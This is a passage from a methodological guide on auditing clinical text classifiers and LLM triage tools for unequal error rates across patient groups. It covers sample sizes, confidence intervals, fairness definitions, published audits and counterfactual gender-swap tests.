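The tool misses 26 of the standard versions, or 13%, and 44 of the informal ones, or 22%. The difference of 9 percentage points comes entirely from the 30 pairs in which the tool missed only one version, the informal one in 24 pairs and the standard one in 6. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 4 to 14 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Clinicians found the same facts in both versions, so the wording is probably the cause.

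For messages in another language, the auditor can compare the classifier's results on the original, the hospital's machine translation and a professional translation. If the classifier catches an emergency in the professional translation but misses it in the machine translation, the translation software is the likely cause. If it misses the emergency in both translations, and clinicians can recognize it in the professional one, the problem is in the classifier. The auditor can check voice messages the same way, by comparing results on an automatic transcript and on one that a person has corrected.

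## Measuring error rates for each patient group

Rewriting a message can show whether its wording changes the label. But to find out how many urgent patients a tool misses in each group, an auditor has to run the tool on real messages or notes from every group and compare its labels with the reference standard. Developers rarely publish such a comparison. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, a review of 45 prominent papers on models for heart disease and COVID-19, found none that evaluated a fairness metric (a measure of how a model's performance differs between groups).

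### Naming the groups in advance

An auditor who compares enough groups will find a gap somewhere by chance. Before running the tool, the auditor should write down which groups to compare, which error matters most and how large a gap would require action. If a gap turns up in some other group, the auditor should collect new data to check it before treating it as a finding.

Auditors usually compare patients by race and sex, but other characteristics may affect a text classifier more. In *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2026) would like to compare older patients by age band, sex or gender, ethnicity, deprivation, preferred language or need for an interpreter, disability, care-home residence and geographic area. For portal messages, an auditor could add patients who write very short messages and those whose relatives write for them.

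### Finding out which group each patient belongs to

Guellil and colleagues could not make any of these comparisons. They trained models to find falls, delirium, dementia and nine other conditions in 2,040 discharge summaries from 200 patients at hospitals in Lothian, Scotland. The organizations that controlled the data were concerned that someone might identify patients, so they did not let the researchers link the summaries to patient identifiers. Without that link, the team had no demographic data and could not tell which summaries came from the same patient. One patient's summaries may therefore have been in both the training and test sets.

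A hospital that audits its own tool can often avoid this problem, because staff who already have access to both the messages and the demographic records can link them and give the auditor only the counts for each group. The hospital should arrange this before the project starts, because Guellil and colleagues had lost their funding and their access to the data by the time they revised their paper. The classifier does not have to receive the group data collected for an audit. Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be more appropriate for auditing a model than for making its predictions.

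Even auditors with access to patient records will find some entries blank. UHN's *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, an account of Canadian research, notes that health records often lack complete information about race. Leaving out patients with missing information can hide some of a tool's worst errors, because the reason it is missing may also make the patient harder to classify. For example, an unconscious patient cannot state their age or preferred language.

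*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) found that a triage model performed worse for patients with missing data. The model uses ambulance notes and vital signs to assign patients at a German emergency department a color for urgency. It identified 86% of all "red" patients, the most urgent, but only 67% of the red patients whose age was missing. Recall (sensitivity) was also lower for patients with missing age in the other three color categories. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper gives no uncertainty intervals for these results and a manual check found that about 30% of the original triage labels were wrong.

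The simplest approach is to report patients with missing data as a separate group. *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions*, a study of a cancer risk model that did not use text, did this for patients of "Unknown" race.

Another approach is to guess each patient's group. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* describes a cancer registry that did not record ethnicity. The researchers estimated it from patients' names with software trained on US census data, Florida voter registrations and Wikipedia, and they kept only the records for which the software could make a prediction. Wrong guesses mix the groups, which usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose a tool misses 10% of urgent patients in group A and 20% in group B. If 5% of the patients assigned to A belong to B, and 30% of those assigned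 to B belong to A, the measured rates will be about 10.5% and 17%, a gap of 6.5 points instead of the true 10.

Guessing race from the notes is riskier. The research that UHN describes tested models that do this and found that many of their disparities were linked to how clinicians wrote the notes. If the same wording also affects the triage classifier, mistakes in guessing a patient's group will be related to the classifier's mistakes, and the measured gap could be too large or too small.

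### Sampling and labeling enough urgent cases

At the UCLA pilot's rate of 1.4%, a sample of 2,000 messages would contain only 28 high-risk messages across all groups, and the false negative rate depends on those alone.

To plan the sample, the auditor chooses the smallest gap worth detecting. If the tool catches a fraction *a* of urgent cases in one group and *b* in the other, the number of urgent cases needed in each group is about

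7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

The factor 7.85 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (at the 5% level) if the gap is real. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample:

| Share of urgent cases caught | Urgent cases needed per group | Messages per group if 10% are urgent | Messages per group if 1.4% are urgent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
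| 90% and 70% | 59 | 590 | 4,200 |
| 90% and 80% | 196 | 1,960 | 14,000 |
| 90% and 85% | 683 | 6,830 | 48,800 |

If the smaller group sends 5% of all messages, the hospital would need an inbox of 39,200 messages to obtain 1,960 from that group.

Clinicians cannot label that many messages, but the auditor can have them label every message the tool flagged and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a group sent 10,000 messages and the tool flagged 500, of which clinicians judge 200 urgent. They also read 950 of the 9,500 unflagged messages, a random tenth, and find 3 urgent ones. Each of these represents ten, so the tool missed about 30 urgent messages and caught 200 of about 230, or 87%. Without this weighting, the auditor would calculate 200 of 203, or 99%.

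The estimate of 87% is still rough because it depends on three messages, and its 95% interval is about 70% to 97%. Clinicians can narrow this interval by reading a larger share of the unflagged messages that are more likely to be urgent, such as those followed by an emergency visit within a week. The auditor then needs to give each of these messages a correspondingly smaller weight.

The reviewers should not see the tool's output. They should review cases from all groups in mixed order, so that fatigue or a change in their standards does not affect one group more than another.

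### Computing the errors and their uncertainty

The auditor should calculate errors at the threshold the hospital uses, after applying all the rules that act on the score. Many studies instead report the area under the curve (the c-statistic), which measures only how well a model ranks patients, not whether it scores one group's urgent patients too low. An urgent message counts as missed if the system skips it, for example because of its language, and leaves it in the ordinary queue.

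Suppose an audit finds 200 urgent cases in two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Urgent cases | 160 | 40 |
| Caught | 144 (90%) | 32 (80%) |
| Missed | 16 (10%) | 8 (20%) |

The tool misses urgent patients twice as often in group B as in group A, but the difference could still be due to chance. The standard error of the 10-point gap is √(0.9 × 0.1/160 + 0.8 × 0.2/40), or about 6.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 13 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 23 points. The data therefore don't rule out that the tool does slightly better for group B, or that it misses 23 more of every 100 urgent patients in group B than in group A.

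Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from group B. Even with unlimited cases from group A, the margin would still be 12 points, so the auditor should spend any remaining review time on group B.

This calculation treats every case as independent. If some patients sent several messages, the tool may make the same mistake on all of a patient's messages, and the true interval is wider. The auditor can allow for this by resampling patients instead of messages. In each round, the auditor draws patients at random with replacement, includes all of each patient's messages, and recalculates the gap. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from a thousand or more rounds.

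Patients whose group is unknown add another kind of uncertainty. Suppose the audit also includes 20 urgent patients with no recorded group, and the tool caught 12 of them. The gap is 24 points if the 12 it caught all belong to A and the 8 it missed all belong to B, and 1 point if the reverse is true. These extremes are unlikely, but they show how much the result depends on the missing group labels.

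The auditor should also check combinations of groups, because they can have gaps that don't appear in the separate comparisons. Suppose each of four groups has 100 urgent patients, and the tool misses 5 English-speaking men, 15 English-speaking women, 15 Spanish-speaking men and 5 Spanish-speaking women. The false negative rate is 10% for men, women, English speakers and Spanish speakers, but it is 15% for English-speaking women and Spanish-speaking men and 5% for the other two combined groups.

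In a second experiment, Roller and colleagues examined a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from notes and other data. They measured its performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between sensitivity and positive predictive value. The area was 0.61 for all patients, 0.57 for women, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. Part of this drop may occur because the area tends to be smaller when the outcome is rarer, and 9% of the Black patients died compared with 13% of all patients.

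Patient groups quickly become very small when characteristics are combined. Two sexes, four racial groups, two languages and three age bands make 48 combinations, and most hospitals will have only a few urgent cases in many of them. The auditor should name a few important combinations in advance and have clinicians read every missed case in the others. Several months of data, or data from several hospitals that use the same tool, can allow more comparisons.

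### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of equality

The interval in the worked example includes both zero and a gap of 23 points, though many papers would report it as "no significant difference between groups". If the true gap were 10 points, an audit with 160 urgent cases in one group and 40 in the other would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. A smaller audit is more likely to miss a real gap, so if a hospital treats a non-significant result as a pass, a classifier with unequal error rates is more likely to pass when it is tested on fewer patients.

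The study of the cancer risk model, for example, used a "calibration factor" that is 0 when predictions match outcomes. The estimate was 0.005 for White patients (interval −0.006 to 0.015) and −0.064 for Black patients (interval −0.134 to 0.011). The researchers described the model as largely calibrated across groups because every interval included 0, but acknowledged that some were wide. The data are compatible with only a small error for White patients, but with one many times larger for Black patients.

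*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* describes the effect of removing features related to race from a model that reads pathology reports. Performance for White, Black and Asian patients changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. Results varied more in smaller groups, and the paper says that small samples limited the precision of those estimates.

To show that two groups have similar error rates, the auditor needs to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and then check that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit. Suppose clinicians and patients agree on 5 percentage points. If the tool really catches 90% of urgent cases in both groups, the audit needs about 760 urgent cases per group for an 80% chance of showing this. Few hospitals will have that many from a small group. Those with fewer can still report the interval and say that the audit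 was too small to determine whether the error rates are similar.

### Three definitions of equal performance

So far, the comparison has been between false negative rates. Researchers have proposed many other measures, and most belong to one of three types:

| Measure | What has to be equal in every group | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | The false negative rate and the false positive rate | Error rate balance, equalized odds |
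| Equal predictive value | The share of flagged patients who are truly urgent | Predictive parity |
| Calibration | The share of patients who are truly urgent at each score | Sufficiency |

"Equal opportunity" is a weaker version of the first measure that requires only equal false negative rates. Some definitions of calibration require only that a score of 0.2 mean the same risk in every group, while stricter ones require that risk to be 20%. A fourth measure, demographic parity, requires the tool to flag the same share of each group, whether or not the groups are equally ill. This makes little sense for triage, because a group with a higher rate of emergencies should be flagged more often.

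A tool usually cannot satisfy all of the first three at once. This problem became prominent through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed mathematically that equal predictive value led to unequal error rates because the groups reoffended at different rates (51% of the Black defendants in the data, compared with 39% of the White defendants).

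The same argument applies to triage. Let *p* be the prevalence, the share of a group's patients who are truly urgent. Among *N* patients, the tool correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms on average. Dividing the false alarms by the *N* × (1 − *p*) non-urgent patients gives the false positive rate:

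FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but a different prevalence, their false positive rates have to differ. For example, suppose the tool has a PPV of 50% and an FNR of 10% in both groups:

| Per 1,000 patients | Group with 20% urgent | Group with 10% urgent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Urgent | 200 | 100 |
| Urgent and flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Not urgent but flagged | 180 | 90 |
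| Not urgent | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 22.5% | 10% |

Raising the second group's false positive rate to 22.5% would remove that difference, but the tool would then flag about 203 non-urgent patients along with the 90 urgent ones, and the PPV would fall to 31%. The two groups can have the same error rates and the same PPV only if urgent cases are equally prevalent in both or the tool makes no false alarms.

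A similar conflict affects the scores themselves. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) considers a calibrated score whose average is the same in both groups for urgent patients (*y*) and for non-urgent patients (*x*). Calibration makes each group's average score equal its proportion of urgent patients, *p*, so *x*(1 − *p*) + *yp* = *p*, or *x*(1 − *p*)/*p* = 1 − *y*. With prevalences of 20% and 10%, this becomes 4*x* = 1 − *y* in one group and 9*x* = 1 − *y* in the other. Both can be true only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so the tool must predict every case perfectly.

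Unequal prevalence alone does not force a hospital to miss a larger share of urgent patients in one group. In the example above, the tool misses the same share in both groups. The measured difference in prevalence may also be wrong. If reviewers fail to recognize urgent messages from one group, its prevalence will look lower than it is.

### Why a good model can still have unequal error rates

Even a model that uses the available text as well as possible may miss more patients in one group than in another. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of detailed messages and 20% of vague ones are urgent. The model correctly scores them 0.6 and 0.2, and the hospital flags every message scoring above 0.3.

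| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detailed messages (urgent) | 200 (120) | 100 (60) |
| Vague messages (urgent) | 300 (60) | 400 (80) |
| Urgent messages caught | 120 of 180 (67%) | 60 of 140 (43%) |

The scores are calibrated and the PPV is 60% in both groups, but the tool misses far more of group B's urgent patients because they send more vague messages. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that such gaps are normal when the groups themselves differ, and argue that unequal performance is not a reliable sign of an unfair model. They recommend also comparing the groups on the same mix of cases. In this example, weighting group B's messages to match group A's mix would remove the gap.

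An auditor should report both figures, because the weighted comparison indicates that retraining the model would not help, while the unweighted one shows that 57% of group B's urgent patients still wait in the ordinary queue.

Pfohl and colleagues also warn that both comparisons can mislead if the sample does not represent the patients the tool will serve. Suppose an audit includes only messages that nurses escalated, and nurses escalated group B's messages only when the symptoms were unmistakable. Those messages would be easy to classify, so the tool would appear to work better for group B than it does. The auditor cannot detect this from the sample alone and has to find out how the messages were selected.

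### Matching the measure to the clinical decision

*Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, a review, considers calibration particularly important for models that predict risk, and equal opportunity relevant to screening and diagnosis. For a triage classifier, the choice depends on what happens after the tool assigns a label:

| What the hospital does with the output | Measure to compare first | Reason |
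|---|---|---|
| Moves possibly urgent messages to the top of the queue | False negative rate | The patients whom the tool misses wait longest |
| Starts an unpleasant or stigmatizing step, such as questions about drug use | False positive rate and PPV, as well as the false negative rate | A false alarm harms the patient, not just the staff's schedule |
| Shows a nurse the risk score | Calibration | A score of 20% should mean the same for every patient |
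| Fills a few same-day appointments | PPV, and the share of urgent patients who get an appointment | Each appointment for a non-urgent patient is one fewer for an urgent patient |

Equal error rates do not guarantee equal outcomes. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in young children with a fever. If the risk is 2% or more, it recommends taking urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The first version used the child's race, but the third replaced it with the duration of the fever and any history of such infections. This significantly narrowed the gap in sensitivity between Black children and other children.

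The researchers then estimated the consequences of each decision, including catheterization, antibiotics and untreated infection, and combined them into an average score called expected utility. Among 112 Black children, the new version added a catheter recommendation for 27 and removed it for 7. Among 180 other children, it added the recommendation for 8 and removed it for 35. Yet the average utility hardly changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The gap in utility between the groups fell from 0.0151 to 0.0068, a change the researchers report as not significant (p = 0.44). They conclude that making the predictions fairer did not lead to fairer outcomes.

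The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. The estimated gap fell by more than half, and a non-significant result does not prove that the gap stayed the same. The standard deviation reported for the change, 0.0027, is also hard to reconcile with such a large p-value. The researchers based utility on what an insurer or patient might pay, so a child's pain or a late diagnosis counts only to the extent that it costs money. The study is more convincing as a demonstration that auditors should trace each label to the care it leads to.

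### The "80% rule"

Some audits accept a gap if the worse group's result is at least 80% of the better group's. This threshold comes from US employment law. Under federal guidelines, if an employer hires one group at less than four fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate, agencies generally treat this as evidence that the hiring procedure has an adverse impact. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, explain that the rule is only one part of the law on such discrimination. Computer scientists turned it into a general measure of fairness, without the rest of the legal test, and built it into popular software.

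Even its place in employment law is now uncertain. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has asked the White House to review its proposal to rescind the guidelines. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that the government's agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027.

The rule works badly for triage because the result depends on whether the auditor counts the patients the tool caught or those it missed. If a tool catches 90% of urgent patients in one group and 72% in another, the ratio is 0.80 and the tool passes. But it misses 10% of the first group and 28% of the second, nearly three times the rate. If it catches 99% and 98%, the ratio of catch rates is 0.99 but the ratio of miss rates is 0.50, so the tool would fail on misses even though the groups differ by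 only one percentage point.

The rule also does not account for sample size. In the worked example with 40 urgent cases in group B, the ratio of 0.89 passes even though the true gap could be 23 points. A limit on additional missed patients per 100 urgent cases, together with an uncertainty interval, is easier to relate to harm.

### Published audits of note classifiers

Group audits of software that reads clinical notes are still uncommon, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*. Most existing audits cover research tools or screening programs rather than triage, but the measurement problems are the same.

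*Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (2021), an early and influential study, audited a model that predates the LLMs hospitals now test. The model missed 32% of Black patients who misused opioids and 17% of White patients who did. The Black patients it missed had higher risk scores for death and readmission than the White patients it missed. The researchers removed the gap in miss rates by recalibrating the model.

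*External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* shows how the reference standard can affect measured error rates. Its standard was a questionnaire in which patients reported their own drug use. The classifier flagged 1,081 patients whose answers were negative, but a reviewer who read their charts found at least probable misuse in 533 of them (49%). If patients in one group have more reason to fear the consequences of admitting drug use, a self-reported standard will overstate that group's false positives.

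A later tool shows how error rates and predictive value can lead an auditor to different conclusions. *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm* found similar false negative and false positive rates for Black and White patients, but 29% of the flags for Black patients were wrong, compared with 22% for White patients. If the error rates were exactly equal, the formula above would imply that substance misuse was less common among the Black patients. But the false positive rates were 3% or less, so a difference of half a percentage point between them could also explain the result.

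#### Injecting drug use in Australia

*Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* (Goodman‐Meza, Martinello and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLMs on discharge summaries from 859 patients at a Sydney hospital. A reviewer found evidence of current or past injecting drug use in 149 of the patients. Llama 3.3, an older open model, scored best overall. It identified 82% of these 149 patients and raised almost no false alarms.

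The tool did much worse for older patients. It identified 107 of the 121 people under 52 who injected drugs (88%), but only 15 of the 28 who were 52 or older (54%). The older patients made up 19% of the cases but 48% of the misses. The gap is 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 54, so it is unlikely to be due to chance even though the sample is small. Most misses involved subtle or indirect wording, and 17 of the 27 concerned past drug use. Perhaps the tool missed older patients more often because more of them had stopped injecting years earlier.

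The problem would not have shown up in the percentage of unflagged patients who had no record of injecting, which was 96.8% for older patients and 95.8% for younger ones. The older group looks slightly better only because injecting was rarer in it.

The paper also applies the 80% rule. Its counts show that the tool flagged about 42% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients and 12% of other patients, although the paper reports that the tool flagged a smaller share of the first group. The column headed "demographic parity" gives the share of patients the tool did not flag, 57.9% and 88.3%. Most of the difference in flagging reflects the reviewer's labels, which recorded injecting drug use in 46% and 15% of the two groups. The tool's sensitivity was higher for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients (89% compared with 80%), but with only 35 cases in that group, this difference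 could easily be due to chance.

One person labeled all the summaries and reviewed the tool's errors, so the audit has no independent check on whether the labels were equally accurate for each group.

#### Cancer records of US veterans

He, Moldenhauer and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies*, built a set of search rules to find information in the notes of veterans with blood and lymph cancers. They tested it on 89 notes about White veterans and 106 notes about Black veterans:

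| Information | Mentions in White veterans' notes | Found | Mentions in Black veterans' notes | Found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Main diagnosis | 277 | 93% | 485 | 85% |
| Substance use | 104 | 61% | 148 | 76% |
| Cancer stage | 71 | 69% | 116 | 60% |
| Ability to carry out daily activities | 54 | 96% | 73 | 96% |
| Exposure to toxic substances | 29 | 62% | 5 | 60% |

The rules missed more diagnoses for Black veterans and more substance use for White veterans, and both differences were statistically significant. A single overall score for each group would have averaged these opposite errors and could have made the tool look fair.

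For cancer stage, the gap is 9 points, with an interval of about −5 to 23. The true interval is probably wider, because one note can contain several mentions. He and colleagues describe the results as not statistically different, but a large disadvantage for Black veterans remains possible. For toxic exposures, which can determine whether a veteran qualifies for benefits, the test was impossible because the Black veterans' notes contained only five mentions.

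The sampling may also have made the tool look better than it is. To find enough examples, the researchers added notes that contained keywords such as "Agent Orange", and the tool searches for some of the same words. Notes that describe an exposure in other terms were less likely to be tested. If clinicians use those other terms more often for one group, the audit would underestimate how often the tool misses exposures in that group.

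#### COVID symptoms

Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, compared three tools that search notes for symptoms of COVID-19 and long COVID. BioMedICUS relies on rules and a medical dictionary, while the other two are small Llama models that the researchers fine-tuned. This is the average recall across 14 symptoms that patients reported having:

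| Tool | Asian | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BioMedICUS | 75% | 80% | 85% | 80% | 82% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 64% | 67% | 70% | 67% | 69% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 74% | 79% | 84% | 82% | 85% |

All three tools did best for White patients and worst for Asian patients. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a pattern than three independent results would be, because the tools read the same notes, and an unusual note or a wrong label could have lowered all three results at once. The test set with demographic data contained about 150 patients, of whom about 10 were Asian and 30 were Black. Even if all 10 Asian patients had a symptom, missing it in one of them would lower recall for that symptom among Asian patients by 10 points, and recall for rarer symptoms would depend on one or two people.

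Thakkar and colleagues gave confidence intervals for each symptom but not for each group. They concluded that both Llama models had problems with demographic fairness and that BioMedICUS was generally stronger. BioMedICUS outperformed LLaMA2-13B in every group, but its gap between Asian and White patients was 10 points, the same as for LLaMA3-8B. LLaMA2-13B had the smallest gap, at 6 points, but missed the most symptoms in every group.

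## Changing only the patient's description and comparing the answers

If a tool misses urgent cases more often in women than in men, it may be treating the word "female" as a sign of lower urgency, or the women's notes may have been vaguer. A counterfactual test separates these explanations. The auditor gives the tool two versions of the same case that differ in one detail, such as the patient's sex, and compares the answers. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changes.

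### How to run the test

1. Take real cases and change one detail. State the detail in both versions. If one version says "Black" and the other does not mention race, the test also measures how the tool reacts to any mention of race.
2. Remove cases in which the detail changes the medical meaning, such as pregnancy or testicular pain. If the detail might matter, have clinicians rate each version separately before running the tool.
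3. Run every text at least twice without changing anything, even at a "temperature" of 0, the setting meant to make an LLM's output repeatable.
4. Add two kinds of control. A harmless edit, such as replacing one woman's name with another, shows how much the tool reacts to any change. An edit that should matter, such as adding a seizure, shows whether the tool still responds to medical facts.
5. Report both the flip rate and the direction of the flips, and count separately the flips that would change the patient's care.

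The flip rate measures how often changing the patient's description changes the tool's answer, while the direction of the flips shows whether one group is rated less urgent more often. Suppose 120 of 1,000 pairs flip when the auditor switches the patient's sex. If the woman's version is less urgent in 60 pairs and the man's in the other 60, the tool is unstable but neither sex is disadvantaged on average. If the split is 90 to 30, the woman's version is less urgent more often, by a margin of 6% of all pairs. Chance alone could easily produce a margin of up to about 2% (1.96 × √120 / 1,000), so this would be strong evidence of a systematic difference.

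### Switching gender in 9,346 emergency cases

Young and Matthews (2026) ran one of the larger tests of this kind in *EQUITRIAGE*. They built short case descriptions from emergency records at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, each with the patient's age, main complaint, vital signs, pain score and medicines. The records contain no names, so the researchers added a first name that matched the patient's gender and race. They then wrote a second version of each description, switching the gender and using a name typical of the other gender and the same race, except in 22 cases where the complaint was specific to one sex.

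Five models then assigned an ESI level to both versions in each of the 9,346 pairs, at a temperature of 0. The researchers also ran a "blind" condition, which removed the patient's name, age and gender.

| Model | Pairs that flipped | Times the woman's version was less urgent, for each time the man's was (95% interval) | Pairs that flipped in the blind condition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | 11.9% |
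| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) | 63.5% |

DeepSeek rated the woman's version as less urgent in about 8.2% of all pairs and the man's in about 3.8%, which gives its ratio of 2.15 and a net difference of 4.4 percentage points. Gemini's net difference was about 1.7 points. The Bordeaux model's was 1.1 points, and 2.2 points in the Boston repeat, so Gemini's result is similar to these and DeepSeek's is about twice the Boston figure. Young and Matthews describe their effects as much larger than those of the Bordeaux study, but they compare a ratio with a percentage.

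The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman's version as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man's in only 10. An average across all complaints would hide most of this difference, and a delay in treating chest pain can be fatal.

Comparing outcomes between groups did not reveal the problem. Among patients DeepSeek assigned the same ESI level, hospital admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. A net shift of 4.4 points moves too few patients between levels to change those rates much.

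### How much of the flipping was random

According to the study's appendix, blinding deleted the whole line containing the patient's name, age and gender, and changed any remaining pronouns to "they". Nothing else differed within a pair, so the two versions became identical and any flips between them are random variation. Faulty editing is unlikely to explain the flips, because Gemini received the same kind of blinded text and flipped in only 0.5% of pairs.

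Flips in the blind condition cannot measure sensitivity to gender, because the text does not contain the patient's gender. Young and Matthews instead treat the condition as a way to reduce bias, and report that it left DeepSeek's flip rate "largely unchanged" and increased Nemotron's. Nemotron gave the same text two different levels in nearly two thirds of pairs, which is a serious reliability problem for patients of either sex.

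The researchers decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to random variation. That threshold was far too low for three of the five models. They measured random variation directly only for Gemini, by sending 500 cases twice through a different provider from the one in the main experiment. The answers differed in two of the 499 usable pairs.

The blind flip rates are only a rough guide to randomness in the main experiment. Without the patient's age, a model may be less certain and vary its answers more, which would explain why Nemotron flipped more often on blinded text than on the original pairs. An auditor therefore cannot subtract one rate from the other. Running the model repeatedly on the full original text would have given a proper baseline.

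Young and Matthews conclude that all five models were sensitive to gender beyond random variation. The evidence clearly supports this for two of them, Gemini and DeepSeek. Gemini hardly varied on identical text, so most of its flips must come from the changed name or gender, and they went against women more often than men. For DeepSeek, the evidence is the direction of the flips, not their rate. Random flips should affect both sexes equally, as they did in the blind condition (a ratio of 1.00), so randomness cannot explain DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15.

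A tool can favor one sex without flipping much more often than it does on identical texts. Suppose 240 of 1,000 cases lie on the border between two urgency levels, and a model assigns each level half the time. Identical texts would produce about 120 flips, 60 in each direction. Suppose instead that the model assigns the less urgent level 60% of the time for women and 40% of the time for men. The woman's version would be less urgent in about 86 pairs (240 × 0.6 × 0.6) and the man's in about 38 (240 × 0.4 × 0.4). The flip rate would rise only from 12.0% to 12.5%, but the ratio of flips in one direction to flips in the other would rise from 1 to 2.25. DeepSeek's results closely resemble this pattern.

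The evidence for an effect of gender is weaker in the other three models. GPT-4.1-Nano changed its answer about twice as often when the name and gender differed as when the text was identical, but the changes did not clearly favor either gender, so the new name may have caused them rather than the gender. Nemotron's answers slightly disfavored men. Mistral showed no convincing effect of gender.

### Separating the name from the gender

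Changing the name and gender together leaves open which of them matters. For DeepSeek and Gemini, Young and Matthews also tested each change separately.

For DeepSeek, switching only the gender gave a ratio of 1.57, while replacing the name with another of the same gender gave 1.02. Changing the word for the patient's gender was therefore enough to produce a tilt, and a matching name made it stronger. The same-gender name change, a harmless edit, still flipped 9.9% of pairs, compared with 12.0% for the full switch, so most of DeepSeek's flips would probably have occurred after any small edit, or with no edit.

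For Gemini, changing only the gender flipped the answer in 19.2% of pairs and changing only the name flipped it in 18.5%, but changing both flipped it in just 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that a name matching the gender makes the model's answers more stable. A simpler explanation is that a change of provider may have caused many of the flips. They ran the gender-only and name-only tests through a different provider and collected one new answer per pair, which implies that they compared the new answers with the original ones from the first provider. Flips caused by the change would affect both sexes about equally and pull the ratio toward 1, so Gemini's ratio of 1.00 for gender alone does not show that gender had no effect.

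The researchers also removed the name and gender but kept the age. DeepSeek's ratio was then 1.25, and they attribute the remaining imbalance to age. But both versions of a pair have the same age, so age alone cannot explain a difference between them. The imbalance more likely comes from the original, gendered records used for the comparison.

### Headaches in young women and men

Sex can influence a model's answer through a diagnosis that is more common in one sex. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, described two weeks of constant headache with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Only the patient's stated age and gender changed. Three models answered each version 30 times, choosing between an emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. These are the shares of answers that recommended an emergency room:

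| Patient's age | Gemini 3.5 Flash, women / men | Claude Sonnet 4.6, women / men | GPT-5.4-mini, women / men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 0% / 23% | 7% / 97% | 7% / 67% |
| 38 | 0% / 33% | 100% / 100% | 73% / 93% |
| 65 | 90% / 90% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Thirty repeats per version are enough to rule out random variation as the cause of the large gaps at age 25, but a different headache case might give different results.

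Wong attributes the gap to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain without a known cause. It mostly affects women of childbearing age, who have it five to nine times as often as men. All of Claude's answers for 25-year-olds of both sexes mentioned this condition, but 97% of those for men also raised a possible brain mass, such as a tumor. The models rated severity similarly for women and men, so an auditor who compared only severity scores would have missed the gap.

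The explanation fits Claude better than Gemini. Gemini mentioned a mass in 26 of its 30 answers for 25-year-old women but never sent them to an emergency room. But even Claude diagnosed 87% of the 38-year-old women with intracranial hypertension and still sent all of them there. So the diagnosis may have influenced the recommendation but did not determine it. Asking the models for an urgency level without a diagnosis would test the explanation more directly.

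No clinician decided which recommendation was right. Wong argues that the symptoms need urgent assessment whatever the cause, because intracranial hypertension can permanently damage vision. That argument is reasonable, but the three options were coarse, and many of the answers that recommended that women make an appointment also called for urgent or prompt evaluation.

### When sex or age is a legitimate clue

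Sex and age sometimes change how likely a dangerous illness is. Lower abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman may come from a pregnancy outside the womb, and chest pain is more likely to mean heart disease at 65 than at 25. A tool that ignored these facts would pass a counterfactual test but give worse care.

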